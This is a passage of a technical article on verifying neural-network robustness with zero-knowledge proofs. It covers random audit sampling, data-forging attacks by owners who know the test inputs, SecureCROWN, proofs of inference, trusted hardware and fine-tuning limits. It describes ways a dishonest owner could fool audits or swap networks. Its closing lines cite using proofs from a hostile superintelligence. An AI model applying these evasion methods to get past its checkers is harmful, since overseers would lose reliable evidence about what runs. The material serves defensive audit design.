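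A prover with 300 certificates to produce could also save time by combining their lookups into one argument and processing each table once instead of 300 times. The three-layer network with 20 units per layer takes 43 seconds to prove, and the one with 1,024 units per layer takes 102 seconds. Almost all of the 43 seconds appears not to depend on the network's size, so sharing the tables might save up to 40% of the time on the larger network, though the prover would need more memory to hold many transcripts at once.

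## Choosing the test inputs, and keeping them secret

A box with a radius of 0.1 around a 784-pixel image contains at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of all possible images, so even 300 such boxes cover almost none of them. Many certificates are still useful as statistical evidence. If the inputs are drawn fairly at random, the share that can be certified is an estimate of the same share among untested inputs. Proving 300 claims takes hours on one core and minutes on many, so making the draw fair is the harder problem.

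### Commit first, then draw

The owner must not know the inputs when fixing the weights, and must not be able to influence the draw afterwards. The checker should not control it either. A hostile checker could pick inputs that are likely to fail, and outsiders might suspect a friendly one of picking easy inputs. A joint draw removes both worries:

1. The checker collects a large pool of inputs with their correct classes, numbers them and publishes a commitment to each.
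2. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights and another to a random number.
3. The checker announces a random number of its own, and the owner then reveals the committed one. Their sum, modulo a fixed large number, is the seed.
4. A public program turns the seed into 300 positions in the pool, and the checker opens those 300 commitments.
5. The owner delivers a certificate for each of the 300 inputs.

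Neither party knows the other's number when choosing its own, so the seed is random as long as one of them is honest. The owner could still refuse to reveal the committed number, so a refusal has to count as a failed audit. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the program could turn the seed directly into distances, angles and speeds. Photographs and symptom reports don't come from a formula, so they have to be drawn from an existing pool.

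Every drawn input counts towards the result, and a missing proof is a failure, whether the certifier returned "unknown", the program crashed or the owner gave no reason. If owners could quietly drop inputs, the owner of a network that can be certified on only 30% of them could collect 300 certificates from about 1,000 draws. Every audit must count too. A network that can be certified on 98% of inputs has a 0.23% chance of passing on all 300, so an owner who could restart with a new commitment after each failure would pass after about 430 attempts on average.

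A wrong prediction should also count as a failure, because otherwise a network that labels every image a 7 would pass. The claim for each drawn input should therefore use the correct class as $c$, not the predicted one, so that the audit estimates certified accuracy.

### What 300 out of 300 means

Let q be the share of the distribution on which the network would get a certificate. The chance that all of n independent draws succeed is $q^n$. If q is below 0.99, this chance is below

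$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a network passes the robustness check on all 300 randomly chosen inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that it would pass on at least 99% of the input distribution. The 95% means that a network below the 99% mark would pass fewer than one in 20 such audits. This assumes that the pool from which the 300 inputs were drawn is itself a random sample of the inputs that matter.

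Showing a higher pass rate takes a larger sample. The number of inputs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate being ruled out, so showing a 99.9% pass rate takes about 3,000 inputs and showing 99.9999% takes about 3 million.

A single failure among the 300 lowers the guaranteed share from 99% to 98.4%. Demanding no failures at all is also harsh on good networks, because one that certifies on 99.9% of inputs would still fail about a quarter of its audits. A larger sample with a few permitted failures works better:

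| Inputs drawn | Failures allowed | Chance that a 99% network passes | Chance that a 99.9% network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 0.07% | 0.11% |

The parties have to agree on both numbers before the draw.

Most image classifiers cannot be certified on 99% of inputs. The best certified accuracy among the six networks from the 2026 competition was 66%. If a network matches that rate by certifying on 198 of 300 sampled inputs, the sample guarantees a certified share of at least about 61% among the inputs it was drawn from.

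### What a random sample leaves out

The result applies only to the distribution the pool was drawn from. If a hospital collects its pool in summer and uses the network during a winter flu epidemic, the share of inputs that pass can be much lower. But if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the pool, a 1% failure share can grow to at most 10%. The proof can't establish that limit of ten, so someone has to justify it separately.

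Each certificate covers the worst case inside its box, but randomly drawn boxes measure only average-case robustness, and attackers can choose their inputs. If 1% of ordinary inputs have no certificate, an attacker who tries 100 of them should find about one, and may find an adversarial example near it. An attacker can also start from an input that would never appear in the pool, such as a pattern that looks like noise.

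Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One risk they name is that users may expect too much when they hear that robustness is "guaranteed". Users could easily misread "99% of random inputs certified" as a 99% chance of withstanding an attack.

### When the owner knows the inputs in advance

Many published audit protocols sample the audit inputs before the owner's commitment, or don't specify the order. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that, in cryptographic audits of accuracy and fairness, an owner who knows the audit inputs can prepare the training data so that an honestly trained model does well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, such a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit dataset and less than 30% on fresh samples from the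 same distribution.

Every proof in such an audit is valid. The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof applies only to one fixed statement, which here is about one dataset. Adding a proof of correct training does not help, because the training was correct and only the data were rigged. Luck and colleagues also compared the training data with the audit data using two standard statistical tests, one for averages and one for spread, and neither detected the manipulation.

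They then examined nine published systems and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six, including zkCNN, do not specify the timing but suggest audits on public datasets, which an owner can study beforehand.

#### A definition that covers fresh data

Luck and colleagues respond with a definition of security that refers to the distribution instead of the dataset. It uses three conditions. F is the property the checker wants, for example that the model's true error rate is at most t. The test f is what the proof can check, such as the error rate on the sample. F̃ is a slightly weaker version of F, which is needed because no finite sample can separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it. A secure audit must be binding and zero-knowledge as usual, while the other two properties now refer to F and F̃:

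- **Completeness:** an honest owner whose model satisfies F passes, except with a small probability.
- **Relaxed knowledge soundness:** an owner who passes must know a model that matches the commitment and satisfies F̃, except with a small probability.

To "know" the model means that an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could recover it from the owner's program. It is not enough for a matching model to exist, for the same reason that a secret Lean proof about a Hyrax commitment proves nothing about the owner's network.

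In Luck and colleagues' protocol template, commit-sample-prove, the owner commits to the model, the checker draws a sample and sends it to the owner, and the owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes f on this sample. The checker draws the sample alone because Luck and colleagues assume that the checker follows the protocol. The joint draw described above does not require that assumption.

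The template's security proof works for any commitment scheme and proof system with the standard properties. In the proof, an extractor recovers a model from the owner's program, rewinds the program to just after the commitment, and runs it again on a fresh sample. If the second run yields a different model, the owner has broken the commitment. If it yields the same model, that model was fixed before the second sample was drawn, so a model that violates F̃ can pass only by luck. The total soundness error is the proof system's error plus the probability that such a model passes by luck.

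For accuracy, they accept a model if its error rate on n samples is at most t + δ, which guarantees a true error rate of at most t + 2δ. The probability of a wrong decision in either direction is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

Getting below 0.001 takes 10,000 samples with δ = 0.02 and 40,000 with δ = 0.01. The formula needs this many because it has to work for any error rate, including 50%, where sample results vary most by chance. They vary far less near 0%, so the 2,000 inputs in the table above are enough to separate failure rates of 0.1% and 1% about as reliably.

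### From accuracy to robustness

An earlier version, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, lists robustness among the properties these audits assess. But the published experiments cover accuracy and fairness, and the extreme figures come from decision trees, which can memorize single points exactly. Luck and colleagues found neural networks harder to manipulate. For employment data, their networks averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit data and 69.83% on other data, a gap of 19 points instead of 70.

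A robustness audit would be harder to cheat on than an accuracy audit, because memorizing the known inputs isn't enough. The network has to keep the right class across a whole box around each input, with bounds tight enough for the certifier to verify this. But certified training can produce both properties, and a dishonest owner could apply it only around the 300 known inputs. The boxes take up so little of the input space that the network has plenty of room to behave differently outside them. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the gap between robustness on known inputs and on other inputs might be smaller than the same gap for accuracy. A checker should still assume that it can be large.

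Individual certificates still hold despite this finding. If a bank customer gets a certificate for their own application, it is true whatever the owner knew beforehand. Luck and colleagues count FairProof among the systems that avoid the problem for this reason. The problem arises when someone generalizes from a list of certificates to inputs that are not on it.

The template applies unchanged because its theorem holds for any f and F. For the audit with 2,000 inputs, f allows at most seven failures, F requires a certifiable share of at least 99.9%, and F̃ requires at least 99%.

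The checker needs a steady supply of new inputs, because an input the owner has seen is useless for auditing any network that the owner commits to later. With 300 inputs per audit, a pool of 10,000 lasts for 33 audits. Luck and colleagues see two alternatives to collecting more: auditing continuously on real users' queries, or hiding the inputs from the owner during the audit.

### A claim about every input at once

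A proof about the whole input space would make drawing test inputs unnecessary. The obvious claim to prove, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, is false for every classifier that uses more than one class, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore require consistency only where the network is confident. They compute the confidence in a class from the scores with the usual softmax formula,

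$$\text{conf}_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

Under the newer definition, a network is globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class whenever it classifies both with confidence above a threshold τ. An older definition required the same class even if only one of the two predictions was confident. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, but a change within ε makes it 60% sure of a cat. The network violates the older definition but not the newer one. The newer definition suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person.

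To prove such a claim, the certifier has to follow two inputs through the network together. If it treats them as independent, it forgets that they are close. Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes, as Azkaban does. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, they write

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_2, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45e_1 + 0.05e_3.$$

The shared unknown $e_1$ moves both inputs together, while $e_2$ and $e_3$ separate them by at most 0.1. These formulas produce exactly the pairs that the claim is about. A third zonotope starts as the difference between the inputs, $0.05(e_2 - e_3)$, and tracks that difference through every layer. This gives much tighter limits than subtracting two separate results at the end.

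TwoSafe handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and networks with up to 561 inputs. The best earlier tool for global claims reached 15 ReLUs. PANDA's largest networks have 3,072 ReLUs, so global claims are still limited to much smaller networks than local ones.

Nobody has published a zero-knowledge version. It looks feasible, because the steps resemble those that Azkaban already proves, but a Lipschitz bound might be simpler. If a network has confidence above τ in class A, then A's score exceeds every rival's by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 1.39 for a threshold of 80%. For the network to switch from a confident A to a confident B, A's score minus B's must fall from above 1.39 to below −1.39, a drop of more than 2.77. If K is a Lipschitz bound on these differences, changing the input by ε changes them by at most Kε, so the switch cannot happen anywhere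 if Kε is at most 2.77. One proof about K would cover the entire input space, if training has kept K small enough.

A network can exploit a loophole in global claims of this kind if the last layer's weights and biases are divided by 100. This changes no prediction, but it shrinks the score differences so much that the network is rarely 80% confident and passes almost automatically. The checker should therefore also ask how often the network is both confident and correct on random inputs. This requires drawing test inputs again, but each one now needs only a proof of one prediction.

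### When the checker's inputs are secret too

In a PANDA audit, the network's owner eventually sees every input. Some checkers cannot allow that, because the inputs are medical records or because they want to reuse the test. SecureCROWN, which Song and colleagues presented in August 2026, lets the two sides run CROWN together while the data owner keeps the input, the radius and the two classes secret and the network's owner keeps the weights and biases secret. Both know the architecture.

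#### Secret sharing

The parties split every secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it modulo 2^64, and each party holds one. Working modulo 100 to keep the numbers small, the network's owner could split a weight of 7 into 62 and 45. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares of them.

Multiplication needs some prepared randomness: shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. Let the secret numbers be 7 and 5, and let a = 30, b = 81 and c = 30 (because 30 × 81 = 2,430). The parties jointly reveal 7 − a = 77 and 5 − b = 24, which tell them nothing because a and b are random and unknown to both. The product is then

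$$c + 24a + 77b + 77 \cdot 24 = 8{,}835,$$

which is 35 modulo 100, as it should be. Since a, b and c appear only with public multipliers, each party can compute a share of the answer from its own shares. The same trick works for whole matrices, and most of CROWN consists of matrix products.

#### Comparisons by function secret sharing

Finding out whether a secret number is negative is harder, because neither share reveals the sign. SecureCROWN uses function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number and gives each party a key. When both parties evaluate their keys at the same public point, their results add up to the function's value there, but neither key alone reveals the function.

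For a sign test, the public point is the secret number plus a random mask that neither party knows. The keys encode the test "is the number below 0?", shifted by the same mask. The parties get shares of a bit that is 1 if the number is negative and 0 if not, and neither learns the bit. Multiplying the secret number by (1 − bit) gives its ReLU.

#### ReLU bounds without branches

In a joint computation, the parties must not learn whether a ReLU is always active, always inactive or unstable, so they cannot choose its lines case by case. Song and colleagues replace the three cases with one formula for the slope of both lines:

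$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ReLU}(u)}{\text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-l) + \epsilon_s}.$$

The unit's input has lower and upper limits l and u, and $\epsilon_s$ is a small constant, 0.0001 by default, that prevents division by zero. Without $\epsilon_s$, the formula gives the slope of CROWN's upper line in every case. For both units of the network in the CROWN example, the slope is 2.2/2.4 = 11/12.

The lower line passes through 0 and the upper line is higher by α times ReLU(−l). Once the coefficients A include the slopes, the update of the constant in the lower bound is also a single formula:

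$$d \leftarrow d - \text{ReLU}(-A)\,\text{ReLU}(-l).$$

In the example, A is (11/12, −11/12), so d falls from 1.5 to 79/60, and the final bound is again 0.217. The parties perform the same steps for every unit, so the sequence of operations reveals nothing.

Division is the least accurate step. SecureCROWN looks up a rough value w for 1/x and improves it with Newton's method, replacing w with w(2 − xw). This roughly doubles the number of correct digits. For example, 1/2.4 is about 0.41667, and a first guess of 0.4 becomes 0.416.

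The constant $\epsilon_s$ makes the slope slightly too small, so the upper line dips below the ReLU and the bound can be too optimistic. With a constant of 0.1, the bound in the example would rise from 0.217 to 0.268. Song and colleagues show that the default value distorts each line by at most 0.0001, but the error can grow through the layers. They acknowledge that a false certificate is possible in principle when the margin is close to zero, and they leave fixing this to future work. In their tests, SecureCROWN reached the same decision as ordinary CROWN every time, even with a constant of 0.1.

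#### Speed and size

One run takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. The MNIST networks from 2 × 20 to 3 × 256 take 0.1 to 9.9 seconds, and the largest network, for CIFAR-10, takes 151 to 200 seconds. The data traffic grows quickly with depth:

| Network (layers × units) | Parameters | Traffic during the run | Randomness prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
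| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 16,000 | 0.8 MB | 39 MB |
| MNIST, 3 × 256 | 270,000 | 32 MB | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 5 × 256 | 400,000 | 113 MB | 5.7 GB |
| MNIST, 7 × 256 | 530,000 | 239 MB | 11.9 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 × 200 | 940,000 | 604 MB | 31 GB |

SecureCROWN is much faster than PANDA on small networks, although it used four processor threads and PANDA used one core. PANDA needs 23 seconds for its smallest MNIST network. Storage is a bigger burden for SecureCROWN than running time, because each run uses up its randomness, and 300 runs on the CIFAR-10 network would need about 9 TB of it.

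The certifier is the weak point here too. On the CIFAR-10 network, CROWN certified 28 of 52 images at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 100 units, it certified none of 45 images at a radius of two grey levels.

### What SecureCROWN takes on trust

SecureCROWN protects the secrets and gives a correct result only if both parties follow the protocol. At the end, the network's owner sends its share of the margin to the data owner, who adds the two shares. If the network's owner adds 1 to its share first, the margin comes out 1 higher and the data owner cannot tell. This may be acceptable for two parties who already trust each other to follow the protocol, such as a hospital and its software supplier, but it is not enough for auditing an owner suspected of cheating.

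Known techniques can detect such cheating by attaching a secret checksum to every share. Song and colleagues estimated the overhead with a general-purpose system on the 5 × 256 network, where this protection raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 TB. SecureCROWN needs 4.3 seconds and 113 MB for the same network without the protection, so a specialized version that included it might need far less time and traffic than the general-purpose system, but nobody has built one. Even that version would only force the owner to compute honestly with whatever weights it entered. The owner would also have to prove that those weights match the published commitment.

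The prepared randomness comes from a trusted dealer, who must not collude with either party. A dealer who knows the random number *a* and sees the revealed difference between *a* and a secret number can work out the secret. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the dealer with trusted hardware or with a preparatory protocol between the two parties, which would take more computation and communication.

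The data owner also learns the margin's lower bound as a number, not just whether it is positive. Because the radius is secret, the data owner can choose one so close to zero that the bound nearly equals the network's exact margin at that input. Each run then works like a query that returns precise scores, and enough such queries can help someone reconstruct the network. One more secure comparison at the end would hide the number and reveal only its sign, which is all that PANDA's checker learns.

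In return, the network's owner learns nothing about the inputs, not even the result. A checker could therefore run the same 300 secret inputs against every new version of a network, as long as it publishes little about which ones failed. But the checker could not prove the outcome to anyone else, because its only evidence is a pair of numbers that add up to the margin, and anyone can write down such a pair.

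## Tying the certificate to the network in use

An owner can publish a commitment to one network, prove 300 certificates about it and then run a different network. The proofs would not reveal the swap, because they cover only the committed weights, not the network being run. Certifiable networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, so even an owner with no hostile intent has a reason to certify one network and sell a more accurate one.

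Four methods could connect the commitment to the machine. They differ most in whom the checker must trust and whether they work for a system whose outputs the checker never sees, such as a military one.

| Link | Whom the checker must trust | Cost | Works without seeing outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered commitment | the owner | almost nothing | no: it records only what the owner says it runs |
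| Proof for each output | nobody | seconds per image for a classifier, 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time for a large language model | no |
| Trusted hardware | the chip's maker and whoever guards the chip | little extra computation | partly: it shows that a chip loaded the weights, but not where the chip is |
| Inspection | the inspectors' equipment | staff and physical access | yes, for the devices and dates inspected |

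### Registering the commitment

The owner can file the commitment in a dated public register that nobody can alter. This stops the owner from giving a regulator one commitment and a customer another. An inspector can also compare a device with the filed commitment.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) identifies a network by a hash of its weights. Anyone who later obtains a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the result with the original hash. A Hyrax commitment also contains random numbers, so the comparison works only if the owner reveals them. The rules should therefore treat a refusal to reveal them, or a claim to have lost them, as a mismatch.

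### Proving each output

South and colleagues add a proof of inference (running a trained network on an input). Along with each answer, the user gets the hash of the network's weights and a proof that the network with this hash produces that answer from the user's input. If the hash matches the one in an earlier evaluation, the evaluation applies to the network that gave the answer.

The owner can send an answer before proving that it came from the committed network. Running the network produces the values the prover needs, and the slow cryptography can follow seconds or minutes later. Users can also request proofs for only a small random sample of answers. As with random test inputs, checking 300 answers gives a 95% chance of exposing an owner whose answers differ from the committed network's 1% of the time, provided the owner cannot predict which answers users will check.

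Random challenges, however, are weak evidence that the owner of a classifier is running the certified network. The proof shows that the committed network gives this answer for this input, so an owner who runs another network can still produce it whenever the two networks agree. Two good classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs and may differ mainly on adversarial examples, which are the reason for wanting a certificate but will rarely appear in random challenges. Requiring the full list of scores instead of just the class would reveal a substituted network much sooner. If every answer comes with a proof, the user always gets the certified network's answer, whatever the owner ran.

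None of these methods work for a system that keeps its outputs secret. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the input and output too, but then it only shows that the committed network turns some hidden input into some hidden output. The owner could produce that proof on another computer, without using the device in the field.

### The current cost of proving inference

Proving inference is already practical for networks of the size PANDA can certify. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a 2025 system by Xie, Lu and colleagues proves inference for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.2 million parameters, in 2.2 seconds per image on one processor core. PANDA takes 226 seconds for one certificate on a network a fifth of that size.

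Zero-knowledge proofs for language models became feasible soon afterwards. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for GPT-2 that is 279 and 185 times faster than two earlier ones. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation that covers a single token (one word or piece of a word), and presents a system that covers the whole answer.

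DeepProve starts from a language model's finished text and proves that it is the correct output, because reproducing the way the model generates text one token at a time would take a lot of computation inside a proof. It can also divide the work among several machines, which raises its speed to up to 1,855 tokens per minute.

CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that the startup Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. Attestable's technical post, which noze summarizes, gives results for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100 graphics processor. The prover handles up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can take, and rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers. As of August 12, Attestable had not published a soundness analysis, and outsiders could not rerun the tests. It had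 also not named its proof system, so checkers did not know the rules of its proofs and could not rely on them.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source system released in November. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the prover's work grows with the number used.

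| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53–77 | 0.2–0.6 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | 17 s |

The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table does not rank the systems. FlashProve proves 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, it proves 17 tokens per second. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, and the proofs are about 19 MB. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

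A proved answer takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an unproved one, so few providers will prove every answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster option for audits. The prover commits to a record of the run and opens only a few entries, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives weaker soundness.

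The inference proofs and the robustness certificate also have to refer to the same weights. PANDA's commitments use elliptic curves and FlashProve's use hash functions, so a checker cannot compare them directly. The owner could prove that both commitments contain the same weights. For a small classifier, proving inference with PANDA's components would be simpler, since a prediction needs only matrix products and lookups.

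### Why robustness proofs reach only small networks

FlashProve's model has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network, partly because CROWN requires much more arithmetic than a prediction. A fully connected network uses each weight once per prediction, but CROWN multiplies whole matrices together, which takes about 1,900 multiplications per weight on PANDA's largest network. CROWN also needs far more table lookups.

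The amount of arithmetic CROWN needs, relative to a single prediction, increases as networks grow. A fully connected network with 50 layers of 16,384 units would have about 13 billion parameters, and one run of CROWN would take as much arithmetic as 770,000 predictions. Inference proofs can also spread the work on the weights over thousands of tokens, but in a robustness proof each new box has its own coefficient matrices.

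Language models would lack robustness certificates even if proofs took no computation to produce. A robustness proof requires a certifier to accept the network, and certifiers can still handle only tiny transformers. Inference proofs avoid this limit because every network that runs produces an output, and the proof only has to show that the output was computed correctly.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and report what they loaded there. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software and weights and signs the result, and the checker compares the signed hashes with the expected ones. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* warns that attestation does nothing for security if nobody reads the logged reports. In Google's Private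 AI Compute, according to noze, a machine gets its credentials only after its report passes.

The protected program can connect the report to a certificate by computing the owner's commitment from the weights it has loaded and including that commitment in the data the chip signs. The network itself runs at close to normal speed.

In exchange, the checker has to trust the chip. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) lists weaknesses of this approach: proprietary designs, limited memory and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. NVIDIA says the H100's protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". That exclusion matters a great deal here because the owner under suspicion has the chip in its own building and can spend months attacking it.

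Attestation does not require the checker to see any outputs, which makes it attractive for military systems. But the attestation report shows only that a genuine chip somewhere loaded the committed weights. An owner could keep one chip with those weights in an office to answer every request while the devices in the field run something else. Someone would have to inspect the devices to find out which chips they contain.

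A checker who trusts the hardware may not need a zero-knowledge proof. The protected area could run CROWN itself and sign the result. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, uses this approach for safety benchmarks. The audit runs in the protected area, and users can later verify that they are dealing with a model that passed. A zero-knowledge proof would still prevent someone who broke into the chip from forging the certificate, but not from lying about which network is running.

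### Inspecting the device

An inspector with physical access could read the stored weights, compute the commitment using the owner's random numbers and compare it with the one in the register, but the inspector would then see the weights that the owner wants to hide. To prevent this, the two sides would need a small computer that both trust, which runs this check and displays only "match" or "no match". Arms-control researchers have developed similar devices, called information barriers, for inspecting nuclear warheads.

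The inspector also has to check that the processor uses the memory being read, since a device could hold a second set of weights elsewhere. A match is valid only for the day of the inspection. If the owner can load new weights through an ordinary software update, the inspector has to seal the device or make further unannounced inspections.

### When the owner updates the weights

Changing a single weight produces a different network, which the old certificates do not cover. For networks of PANDA's size, the simplest solution is to prove everything again on newly drawn inputs, which takes as much computation as the first audit.

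The alternative is to prove that the update was small. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, let an owner prove in zero knowledge that a fine-tuned network, meaning one that has had further training, differs from a committed one only within a stated limit. They support three kinds of limit on the change to a weight matrix:

- **Size:** the square root of the summed squared changes, called the norm, is at most s.
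- **Rank:** the change is a sum of at most r simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. LoRA, a popular method of cheap fine-tuning, produces changes of this form.
- **Number:** at most k weights have changed.

In a test on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA, the system took 6.2 minutes on one core to generate a proof. The proof was 1.7 MB and took about 10 milliseconds to check. The prototype simulates some of the cryptography rather than running it, so a finished system could be slower.

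Limiting the rank of a weight change or the number of weights changed cannot preserve a robustness bound, because the change can still be any size. In the two-unit network from the CROWN example, the margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 1.5$. Changing the weight of $h_2$ from −1 to −10 is a rank-one change to a single weight, but it lowers the margin at the input (1, 0) from 1.5 to −7.5.

A limit on the norm can preserve the bound. Shang and colleagues point out that the output then moves by at most L times s, where L measures how strongly the output can react to changes in the weights. At a radius of 0.6, CROWN proves that the margin in the example is at least 0.2, and the vector $(h_1, h_2)$ is never longer than 2.42 in that box. If an update changes only the two weights in the margin, and the norm of this change is at most

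$$\frac{0.2}{2.42} \approx 0.082,$$

the margin cannot fall below 0. The updated network is therefore still robust in the box.

In deeper networks, a certificate can survive only much smaller weight changes. Suppose the input vector has length 10 and each of three later layers can stretch a change by a factor of 3. A change of norm s in the first layer could then move the list of scores by 270s and a margin by about 380s, so a certified margin of 1 would survive only if s were below 0.0026. In the GPT-2 test, the limit for some blocks was 3.0, and the actual changes were as large as 2.9. Norm limits might preserve certificates after a small correction, but not after ordinary fine-tuning. The owner would also have to prove the stretch factors, because they depend on the secret weights.

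The published norm test is also weaker than its theorem states. The prover adds up all the changes with random signs, repeats this 40 times and shows that every total is below a threshold. With the error probability of 0.005 that Shang and colleagues chose, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4s. An update that changes a single weight by 4s always passes, because every total is either 4s or −4s. Yet the theorem implies that nearly all accepted updates have a norm below 1.35s. The error comes from using an upper limit on the probability of large totals as a lower limit in the proof sketch.

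In the experiment, the test rejected 498 of 500 updates with a norm of 1.5s spread over the whole matrix. The stated threshold should reject only about one in eight of these, so the program may have used a stricter threshold.

PANDA's components make it possible to avoid the random signs. With Hyrax, the checker can subtract the old commitment from the new one to get a commitment to the changes. A single sum-check then proves the exact sum of the squared changes, as long as lookups show that no change is large enough to wrap around the field.

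### Preprocessing, other models and false inputs

A certificate covers a box around the numbers that enter the network, which are rarely the numbers the sensor measured. Suppose a program stretches the contrast of every photograph so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. If a foggy scene has pixel values from 0.45 to 0.55, this magnifies a small change at the sensor about tenfold. A certificate with a radius of 0.05 then covers sensor changes of only about 0.005.

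The owner can avoid this by committing to the preprocessing together with the network and stating the box in terms of the sensor's readings. Resizing to a fixed format is easy to include because it is usually a linear step, which CROWN can treat as an extra layer. But contrast stretching includes a division, and PANDA has no rule for division.

Combining several networks creates further gaps. If one network finds an object and crops the picture for a second network, shifting the crop by a single pixel can turn black pixels white and put the input far outside any box that the second network's certificate covers. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system chooses among its 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. A small error in that time can make it choose a different network, so the owner needs a certificate for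 every network it might select.

Some combinations of networks are easier to certify. If three networks decide by majority vote and two of them have certificates for the same class in the same box, the vote gives that class throughout the box, whatever the third network outputs.

A robustness certificate doesn't help if the input is false before it reaches the network. A sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than ε, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If an attacker feeds a false position to an aircraft's receiver, the network can give stable advice about an intruding aircraft that isn't there.

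Proofs of inference have the same limitation, because they concern the input the network received, not the scene in front of the camera. A camera could sign its images, much as a chip signs its reports, and the owner could prove that the network's input is a correctly processed version of a signed image. But the checker would then have to trust the camera's hardware, and a signed photograph of a doctored stop sign would still pass.

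## What an accepted certificate tells a rival state

A state has the same reasons as a company to keep a network's weights secret. It also has a stronger one, because an enemy who holds the weights of a weapon can use them to search for inputs that make it fail. A zero-knowledge certificate would let the state prove a fact about the network without revealing the weights. Whether that fact is useful to a rival depends mostly on what the network does and how close the rival can get to the machine that runs it.

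### Evidence that needs no trust in the sender

The rival can write its own checking program from the public rules and run it on its own computers. Checking the proof for PANDA's largest network takes about ten seconds. Neither side has to trust the other, because the proof's soundness holds however the owner cheats, and a true zero-knowledge proof hides the weights even from a checker who breaks the rules. A neutral country or an international agency can check the same file, which would help if the two sides later disagree.

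States may also have quantum computers that companies lack. Hyrax, the commitment scheme in PANDA, is not secure against quantum computers, so an owner with a large one could forge certificates. A rival would therefore have to be sure that the owner had no such computer when it made the proof. A rival with a quantum computer still could not extract the weights from the commitments, because these are equally consistent with every network of the right size.

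PANDA's prototype is not ready for this use, because it leaks information about the weights and nobody has proved its rounding rules sound. The rest of this section assumes that engineers have fixed both problems.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that proofs could help parties who distrust each other in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose adding three parts to an AI system: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a program that proves the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. They argue that any party could audit such a proof with minimal trust in the others. They compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which states ratified largely because each could verify that the others weren't using nuclear activities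 for military purposes. The comparison is one paragraph long, and they don't work out which proofs states would exchange.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. A robustness certificate reaches level 9 on the 0-to-10 scale for proofs, the level for sound bounds and formal proofs, but only level 3 on the 0-to-7 scale for specifications, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties. It has no world model, and they point out that without one, a proof can only cover the relation between inputs and outputs, not the consequences of those outputs.

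Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) note in *Provably safe systems* that checking a proof takes little computation and is reliable whoever wrote it. A complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has 300 lines of Python. Even a hostile superintelligence could not get a false theorem past it, so people could safely use proofs from an AI they do not trust. The same reasoning applies to proofs from a foreign government.

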